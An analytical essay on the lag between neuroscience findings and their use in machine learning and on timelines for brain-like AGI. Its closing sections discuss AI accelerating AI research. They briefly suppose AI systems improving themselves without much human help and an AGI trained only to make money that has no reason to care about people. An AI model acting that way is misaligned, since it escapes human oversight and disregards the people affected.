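The fall in lags to a first working use is much weaker evidence, because too little time has passed for recent findings to show a long lag. Statisticians call this problem censoring. Suppose that half of all findings take 5 years to reach a working system, the other half take 40, and these lags never change. By 2026, all the findings from 1980 have been used, half in 1985 and half in 2020, so their average lag is 22.5 years. The slow half of the findings from 2000 won't be used until 2040, so only the fast half can be counted and the average lag appears to be 5 years.

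The average lag therefore seems to have fallen by more than three quarters, although the true lags are the same. The drop in this example is also sudden, from an average of 22.5 years for findings from 1986 or earlier to 5 years for those from 1987 onward. A historian might mistakenly attribute it to the rediscovery of backpropagation in 1986.

The four real lags have the same problem. By 2026, a finding from 2005 could show a lag of at most 21 years, and one from 2009 a lag of at most 17, so both recent lags had to be shorter than the two older ones to appear in the table. If grid cells and lasting synapses had taken 27 years to reach a working system, as the visual hierarchy did, they would not have reached one until 2032 and 2036, and they would be missing from the table.

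A simple remedy is to count how many findings from each year reached a working system within a fixed period. In the example, half of the 1980 findings and half of the 2000 findings did so within 20 years, so the false trend disappears. Survival analysis, which medical statisticians use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, uses more of the data. It treats a finding from 2000 that engineers still hadn't used by 2026 as having a lag of more than 26 years, instead of leaving it out.

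The number of findings that reached general use within 20 years shows no sign that the lag is shrinking. The visual hierarchy took 50 years and normalization about 30, and grid cells were still not in general use after 21. Lasting synapses are a few years short of the 20-year limit. The six unadopted findings also missed it, but they can't count as evidence here, since they are on the list only because engineers had not used them for at least 20 years.

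### Which cases get onto the list, and when the clock starts

People compile these lists by starting from successful algorithms and looking back for a finding that resembles them. This leaves out failures and also lets in doubtful successes. A history of the two fields in The Transmitter traces dropout to the brain's use of random processes, such as the occasional misfiring of neurons. But dropout's inventors gave a different motivation in their fullest paper on it, published in 2014. They cited a theory that sexual reproduction evolved because genes become more robust when they have to work with a random set of partners. They argued that units in a network become more robust in the same way when they train with a random set of other units.

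The way cases are selected could make the lag appear to shrink even without censoring. People usually trace the origins of an old idea only if it has come into general use, but a paper in a leading journal may be enough for them to trace those of a recent one. The older cases in the table are therefore mostly ideas that became important, which takes time, and the newer ones are ideas that got attention quickly.

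The choice of starting date can also differ between old and new cases. The two-year lag for elastic weight consolidation runs from the latest study its inventors cited, while the thirty-year lag usually given for convolutional networks runs from the earliest. Measured from the latest study, the lag for the neocognitron, an early convolutional network, would be under ten years, because Fukushima also cited recordings from the 1970s. This choice can account for much of the difference between an old, slow case and a new, fast one.

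Four cases would be too few to establish a trend even with consistent dates. Censoring had already made the two recent lags shorter than the two older ones, so only the order within each pair was left to chance. The four lags would therefore fall steadily by chance one time in four, rather than the one time in 24 expected if any order were possible. One of the pairs is 27 years and "about 26", and their order could easily reverse if a historian redated the recordings behind normalization.

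### What citations can measure

Citation counts avoid the problem of a small sample, since there are millions of papers. *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, 2026), an essay by Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, presents an analysis of citations between the two fields. Duarte finds that the connection is real and growing but narrow. Most of what neuroscience gets from AI is tools, and much of what AI gets from neuroscience is classical concepts. He thinks the workings of AI's recent achievements owe "surprisingly little" to neuroscience.

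The number of links can grow without ideas crossing any faster. If engineers were taking up new findings within a few years, recent neuroscience should make up a good part of what they cite, but the borrowing of classical concepts suggests that it doesn't. This evidence is only moderately strong, because engineers keep citing famous papers out of habit. One who cites Hubel and Wiesel in 2026 probably already knew about simple cells. The age of a finding when a field first cites it would be a better guide to speed than the age of all the field's citations.

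The Transmitter published two commentaries alongside the analysis, and both defend neuroscience's influence. One points out that the number of brain-inspired AI papers is rising, and calls this a substantial footprint. The number is a reasonable measure of how much of this work researchers are doing, but AI has grown so much that the number could rise while neuroscience's influence declined. If 1,000 of 10,000 AI papers were brain-inspired in one year and 3,000 of 100,000 were a decade later, the number would have tripled while the share fell from 10% to 3%. The share isn't obviously the right measure of influence either, because some papers matter much more than others.

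According to the same commentary, many design choices in current AI tools parallel properties that neuroscientists attribute to the brain. Such parallels can also arise when the two fields reach similar designs independently, as they did with RMSNorm and Heeger's equation.

According to the other commentary, citation graphs may underestimate what AI owes to neuroscience, and a less quantitative alternative is to track the people who carried ideas between the fields. The history partly supports this. McCulloch and Pitts's citations don't show their debt to physiology, and a study that tracked people would include researchers like Peter Dayan, who worked in both fields.

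But citations can also overstate how much machine learning took from neuroscience. The 2015 version of DeepMind's Atari paper added citations of hippocampus research and two authors who had done such research, but its replay mechanism was the same as in 2013. A citation count would show a new link between the fields in 2015, and so would a study that tracked researchers instead of citations.

A much larger study, Fontaine's *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025), covers the opposite direction, the spread of AI into neuroscience. Fontaine analyzed 855,691 papers that 421 neuroscience journals published between 1970 and 2020, and found AI-related keywords in the titles or abstracts of 26,374, about 3%. He used a language model to place papers with similar titles and abstracts close together on a map, divided the map into nine regions,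 and followed citations between the regions.

AI and neuroscience were still growing together, especially in research on neurodegenerative diseases since the 1990s, but AI methods developed in one area of neuroscience mostly stayed there. Fontaine measured the spread of AI within neuroscience, so his results don't measure how long engineers take to use a finding about the brain. They suggest, however, that ideas can spread slowly even between neighboring specialties whose members publish in the same journals.

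His data are also mildly censored. He included only papers with at least ten citations, and papers from 2019 or 2020 had little time to collect them, so any count of recent papers in his data will be too low.

### How to measure a trend

A sound study would have to choose its findings without knowing whether machine learning later used them. *The evolving landscape of neuroscience* sorts abstracts from 1999 to 2023 into 175 clusters by topic, and researchers could draw findings from these. They might take each year's most-cited experimental results from every cluster, including those engineers have ignored. For comparison, they would need a similar pool of findings from before 1999, because only findings from 2006 or earlier had been available for 20 years by 2026.

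For each finding, researchers would find and date the first model, the first working use and general use, using rules fixed in advance. They would have to keep the three lags separate, since the lag to the first model may well have shrunk while the lag to general use hasn't. They should also count adoptions that didn't last.

Telling transfers from convergences would take the most work, though some of it might be automated. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), a study of papers from the machine-learning conference ICLR, looks for simultaneous discoveries by finding pairs of papers from the same year that share no authors and have almost the same pattern of later influence. As a check, it requires that later papers often cite the two together and that neither cites the other. By this method, simultaneous discoveries are about a tenth as common in AI as in physics.

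The study suggests that posting papers online before publication may be part of the reason. A group that is about to publish sees a rival's paper, cites it, and then looks like a follower. A trend study that relied on citations would count some of these independent discoveries as transfers with very short lags, and more of them in recent decades, when early posting became normal. The same-year rule would also need loosening for comparisons between fields, because Pavlides and Winson's finding and Lin's experience replay were two years apart.

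The number of findings would have to be large, because most discoveries about the brain never reach machine learning. Suppose that 5% of older findings reached a working system within 20 years and that the true rate for newer ones had doubled to 10%. Researchers would need about 430 findings from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting even a change that large at the usual level of statistical significance. The table above has 16 findings from a whole century, and only four of them measure the lag in question.

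## From past lags to the date of brain-like AGI

The history of these lags suggests a simple argument that brain-like AGI is a long way off:

1. Brain-like AGI needs insights from neuroscience.
2. Such insights have taken decades to reach general use in machine learning.
3. Future insights will take as long.
4. So brain-like AGI is decades away.

Even if the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The lag starts when a finding is published, which may have been years ago. The argument also relies on the lag to general use, but the first brain-like AGI would be a first working use. Suppose neuroscientists reported the last necessary finding in 2005. The visual hierarchy's 50-year lag to general use would give a date of 2055, but its 27-year lag to first working use would give 2032. If the finding is still missing, the time until AGI is the lag plus the wait for the finding.

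### Could engineers manage without new neuroscience?

The definition of brain-like AGI includes systems whose builders reinvent the brain's algorithms, so building it doesn't require help from neuroscience. Engineers developed experience replay, temporal-difference learning and RMSNorm without copying recordings from the brain. According to an essay in Asterisk by neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, Byrnes thinks AI researchers will likewise naturally arrive at the same broad design that evolution did. A system with this design learns a model of the world, uses it to imagine the results of possible actions, and keeps updating it. Marblestone notes that LeCun's proposed route to AGI is similar.

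Engineers might also need only findings that are already published. Marblestone thinks that modern AI has "substantially mastered" network designs and learning rules, and that neuroscience can help most with training signals, which tell a system what to learn. If he is right, engineers don't have to wait for a full account of the cortex.

Recent history gives some reason to doubt that engineers will arrive at brain-like designs without help from neuroscience. According to The Transmitter's essay on the divergence of the two fields, transformers have no recurrent connections and no internal sense of time. ChatGPT can't wait ten seconds before answering unless it runs a separate program. The most successful design in AI is therefore less like a brain than the recurrent networks it replaced were. Engineers have also worked on model-based reinforcement learning since at least 1990, when Sutton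 described Dyna, but Byrnes still calls the brain's version of it "yet-to-be-invented". This suggests that the brain's version is hard to find without a hint, but the evidence is weak because most of the field was working on other things.

Someone who thinks brain-like AGI is far off can also argue that the facts needed to build it may not have been discovered yet. Marblestone himself calls our knowledge of neuroscience "primitive". If the facts are missing, engineers can't build it sooner by reading more papers.

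But people can have data without understanding it, as neuroscientists did before the prediction-error theory of dopamine. A more discouraging example, from The Transmitter's essay, is ChatGPT. People at OpenAI can inspect every weight, yet this has not led to a deep understanding of how the model works. Neuroscientists might be in the same position even with a complete wiring diagram of a human brain.

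### How much "decades" rests on

Only two transfers in the table of sixteen cases have a measurable lag to general use. The lag was 50 years for the visual hierarchy and about 30 for divisive normalization, which engineers dropped soon afterwards. Replay and dopamine don't show how long engineers take to use a discovery about the brain, though they are often cited as examples. Marblestone describes DeepMind's 2013 Atari agent as partly "a digital echo of hippocampal replay and dopamine-based learning", but the two fields arrived at replay independently, and the idea behind dopamine-based learning passed from machine learning to neuroscience.

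Removing these cases doesn't shorten the remaining lags, and the unadopted findings suggest that engineers may take much longer than 50 years to use a typical finding, if they ever do. This is a reasonable defense of the claim that transfer is slow, but many of those findings may have been neglected because they weren't very useful to engineers. A finding that made AGI possible would be extremely useful, and companies now spend enormous sums looking for anything that is.

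### The computation in a human lifetime

If most of the old delay was a wait for compute and data, it may not recur. In 2020 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to simulate a brain from birth to age 30. Her middle estimate was

10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

She thought this would have cost about $10 million in 2019. By outside estimates, OpenAI used roughly 20 times as many operations to train GPT-4 in 2022.

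Cotra gave this approach only 5% of the weight in her forecast. She multiplied the total by about 1,000, partly because existing networks need far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. She also thought that some company would already have built AGI if it were so cheap. Byrnes responds to both points in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). He assumes for the sake of argument that the brain's learning algorithm is fundamentally different from deep learning. The brain's algorithm should then need about as much data as a brain does, and nobody has built a system with it because nobody knows what it is.

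Byrnes expects a computer to need fewer operations than Cotra's starting figure. A programmer who understands what a circuit does can reproduce its function without simulating its neurons. For example, if 30 neurons in a loop produce a steady rhythm, one line of code with a sine wave can replace them. Even with Cotra's factor of 1,000, the total would be 10²⁷ operations, about 50 times the estimate for GPT-4, which is now within reach of the largest companies.

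If these estimates are roughly right, the 23-year wait between the zip code network and AlexNet wouldn't recur, because the hardware would be ready before the algorithm. A delay like the 18 years before the neocognitron is harder to rule out, because the field lacked a design rather than hardware. Turning a good description of how the cortex learns into a working program might also take a long time. It would probably take less than 18 years, because neuroscience now has many more people who can write such programs, but nobody has yet had to write one for an algorithm as complicated as the cortex's may be.

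### Byrnes's three estimates

Byrnes divides the remaining work into understanding the parts of the brain that learn, understanding the parts that steer the learning, and engineering.

The learning parts include the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum and make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. Byrnes thinks they produce random, useless output early in life and become useful through experience. He thinks researchers could plausibly work out their algorithms within a decade or two, but he won't commit to 5, 20 or 100 years.

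The steering parts, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, control innate reflexes and send the learning parts signals such as reward. Byrnes thinks an AGI would need only a few of their functions, perhaps a drive to explore and a tendency to pay attention to people and language. Engineers have already given game-playing programs a form of curiosity, and software that detects human speech is easy to build. He excludes guilt, sympathy and the sense of fairness, because high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of the usual social instincts and are still generally intelligent. He says a competent researcher might get the steering parts right after a couple of tries, or they might turn out to be very hard. Researchers can also work on them while others study the cortex, so they may not add to the total time.

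In 2021, Byrnes used the history of deep learning to estimate how long the engineering would take. Seven years passed between AlexNet in 2012 and GPT-2 in 2019, while engineers built the standard software and specialized chips. He expected much of this to carry over to a new algorithm, so his middle guess was 3 to 6 years. He considered less than ten years "plausible", meaning a probability of more than about 25%. His more recent estimate is "only a couple years".

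Byrnes's choice of starting date makes the engineering look quick. AlexNet was an improved version of a kind of network that had worked since 1989, when it was used to read zip codes, and 30 years passed between that first network and GPT-2. A new algorithm might at first be more like the 1989 network than like AlexNet. Byrnes could reply that the 1989 network was mostly held back by hardware, which is fair as long as the new algorithm runs well on existing chips.

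Training time is another uncertainty. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, with about 10²³ operations in 14 days. At the same speed, 10²⁴ operations would take 140 days. But a brain-like algorithm might be harder to divide among hundreds of chips. Byrnes considers a comparison of supercomputers with brains that suggests training could take decades, because moving signals between chips may be slower than the calculations. He doubts this, partly because most connections in the brain are short and would stay within one chip. He thinks it is at least plausible that training would add less than five years.

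In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, then adds that it could take more than 25 or less than 5, and ends with "Shrug". The range is best read as a statement of how little he thinks anyone knows about the timing.

### What the steering parts might add

Marblestone thinks AI researchers still have the most to learn from neuroscience about the brain's steering parts. He is especially interested in Byrnes's explanation of how innate circuits respond to learned ideas. For example, someone may feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, even though genes can't build a circuit that recognizes scientists.

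Byrnes proposes that the learning parts contain hundreds or thousands of predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular signal from the steering parts, such as the signal to laugh or to run away. Inputs that don't improve the prediction lose their influence. A baby might laugh at being tickled because an innate circuit detects slight danger in an otherwise safe situation. The predictor for laughter learns what such situations have in common, and years later it can respond to a joke.

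Some indirect evidence supports this theory. A 2023 study of mice found that a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put detailed instructions there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning center. But both results would also fit other theories in which animals have many innate drives. Marblestone says the details are far from confirmed, and that testing them would probably take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

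How much time this adds depends on what people want to build. If Byrnes is right that social instincts aren't necessary for intelligence, a company could skip this research and build a capable AGI with a simple reward for making money. Byrnes considers that likely and very dangerous, because such a system would have no reason to care about people. An AGI with something like human kindness would need the longer research that Marblestone describes. Slow progress on the steering parts might therefore delay only the safer kind of brain-like AGI.

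### Adding up the years

The time to brain-like AGI can be written as a sum:

total = insight + transfer + engineering

Insight is the time until neuroscientists publish the last finding or theory that engineers need. Transfer is the time from then until somebody has a small working version of the algorithm, and engineering is the time from that version to AGI. The numbers below are illustrations, not forecasts.

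| Scenario | Insight | Transfer | Engineering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The findings are already in print | 0 | 10 | 5 | 15 years |
| A discovery in 20 years, then quick use | 20 | 2 | 5 | 27 years |
| A discovery in 20 years, then the old delays | 20 | 18 | 9 | 47 years |

The ten years in the top row are a guess at how long someone would take to recognize which published findings matter and combine them. The middle row is close to Byrnes's view that someone who has worked out the cortex's learning algorithm can more or less write it down as a program, leaving little to transfer. The bottom row uses the 18 years from Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy to the neocognitron and the nine years from the neocognitron to the zip code reader.

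A step is rate-limiting if it determines most of the total delay, so that speeding up the other steps changes little. In the top row, transfer comes closest to being rate-limiting, since halving it saves five years, while halving engineering saves two and a half. In the middle row, insight is clearly rate-limiting. Increasing the insight time from 5 years to 100 raises the total from 12 years to 107, while increasing the engineering time from 2 years to 10 raises it only from 24 years to 32. In the bottom row, insight and transfer take almost equally long, so no single step dominates.

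The history of lags matters most if the needed findings are already published or if the old delays recur. It hardly matters in the middle row, where most of the 27 years pass before any lag begins. A forecaster who believed the middle row would learn more from asking neuroscientists how close they are to the findings than from studying past cases such as the neocognitron.

The sum can also be misleading when several findings are missing, because the last one to arrive sets the date. Suppose researchers need three unrelated findings, and each is equally likely to turn up at any time in the next 40 years. The average wait is 20 years for any one of them but 30 years for all three. But the steps can also overlap. Engineers can build early versions with two of the three findings, and may discover that they don't need the third.

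### What happens when AI does the research

AI systems are already speeding up part of this work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes ways to track this change, including measuring the share of research and development that AI performs. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (September 2026) reports the company's figure for its own model.

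Two months later, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, made a more independent estimate, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes. On a combined index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. The 1.9 estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

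These figures describe well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how far they apply to less well-specified work. Outsiders also cannot check some of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

Engineering would benefit most directly, because METR measured the same kind of work. Transfer might also benefit, because an AI system can read far more neuroscience than any engineer and can check its work when it turns a published model into a program. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which an AI system must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is much easier than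 recognizing that it matters for AGI, but it used to take people a lot of time.

If transfer and engineering each took half as long and insight took the same time, the total would fall from 15 years to 7.5 in the top row of the table, from 47 to 33.5 in the bottom row, and only from 27 to 23.5 in the middle row, where most of the time passes before anyone makes the discovery.

Anthropic has already met this kind of limit in its own work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), Claude produced code so quickly that people's reviews of it became the bottleneck. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, which says how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster:

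speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

Here s is the share of the original time that stays the same and k is how much faster the rest becomes.

Much of the neuroscience work that AI doesn't speed up is work with animals. Faster coding doesn't make a mouse learn a maze sooner or a monkey recover from surgery more quickly. Yang's group had to wait months to find out whether new dendritic spines last that long. Suppose half the time in the insight stage goes to experiments like these, and AI makes the analysis, simulation and writing ten times faster. The speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, so 20 years become 11. Even if the other work took no time, the experiments would still take ten years. Kwa, a researcher at METR, similarly argues that if everything other than coding at an AI company is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit.

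*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a less strict model and reaches a more optimistic answer. It estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if its models are improving twice as fast. Cotra assumes that thinking and experiments are about equally important and can partly replace each other, so progress grows with the square root of the amount of thinking. After allowing for good ideas getting harder to find, she concludes that AI may be making the researchers about ten times faster, though she calls this very uncertain.

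If the same square-root rule held in neuroscience, ten times as much thinking with no extra experiments would make progress about 3.2 times as fast, so 20 years would become a little over 6. This could happen if better theories let neuroscientists choose more informative experiments or learn more from old recordings, as Montague and Dabney's groups did. Laboratories could also test more animals at once, which costs money and needs trained staff but doesn't require any animal to learn faster. The 11-year figure is more realistic if each experiment has to wait for the result of the previous one.

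Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's evaluators didn't see any bottleneck that would stop AI research from speeding up further over the next year. That doesn't tell us much about animal experiments, because AI companies mostly run their experiments on chips. The finding matters more if engineers can reinvent the brain's algorithms. They could then test thousands of candidates on computers without animal experiments, and the insight stage would speed up along with the rest.

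Conventional AI could also overtake the whole process. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of the current acceleration implies superintelligence within a year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks AI systems may soon be able to improve themselves without much human help. Byrnes doubts that language models can get that far, pointing out that they can't found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human intervention. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". If Byrnes is wrong, language models could do much of the remaining work on brain-like AGI, and would have to wait for new data from mice only if the existing data didn't contain the missing facts.
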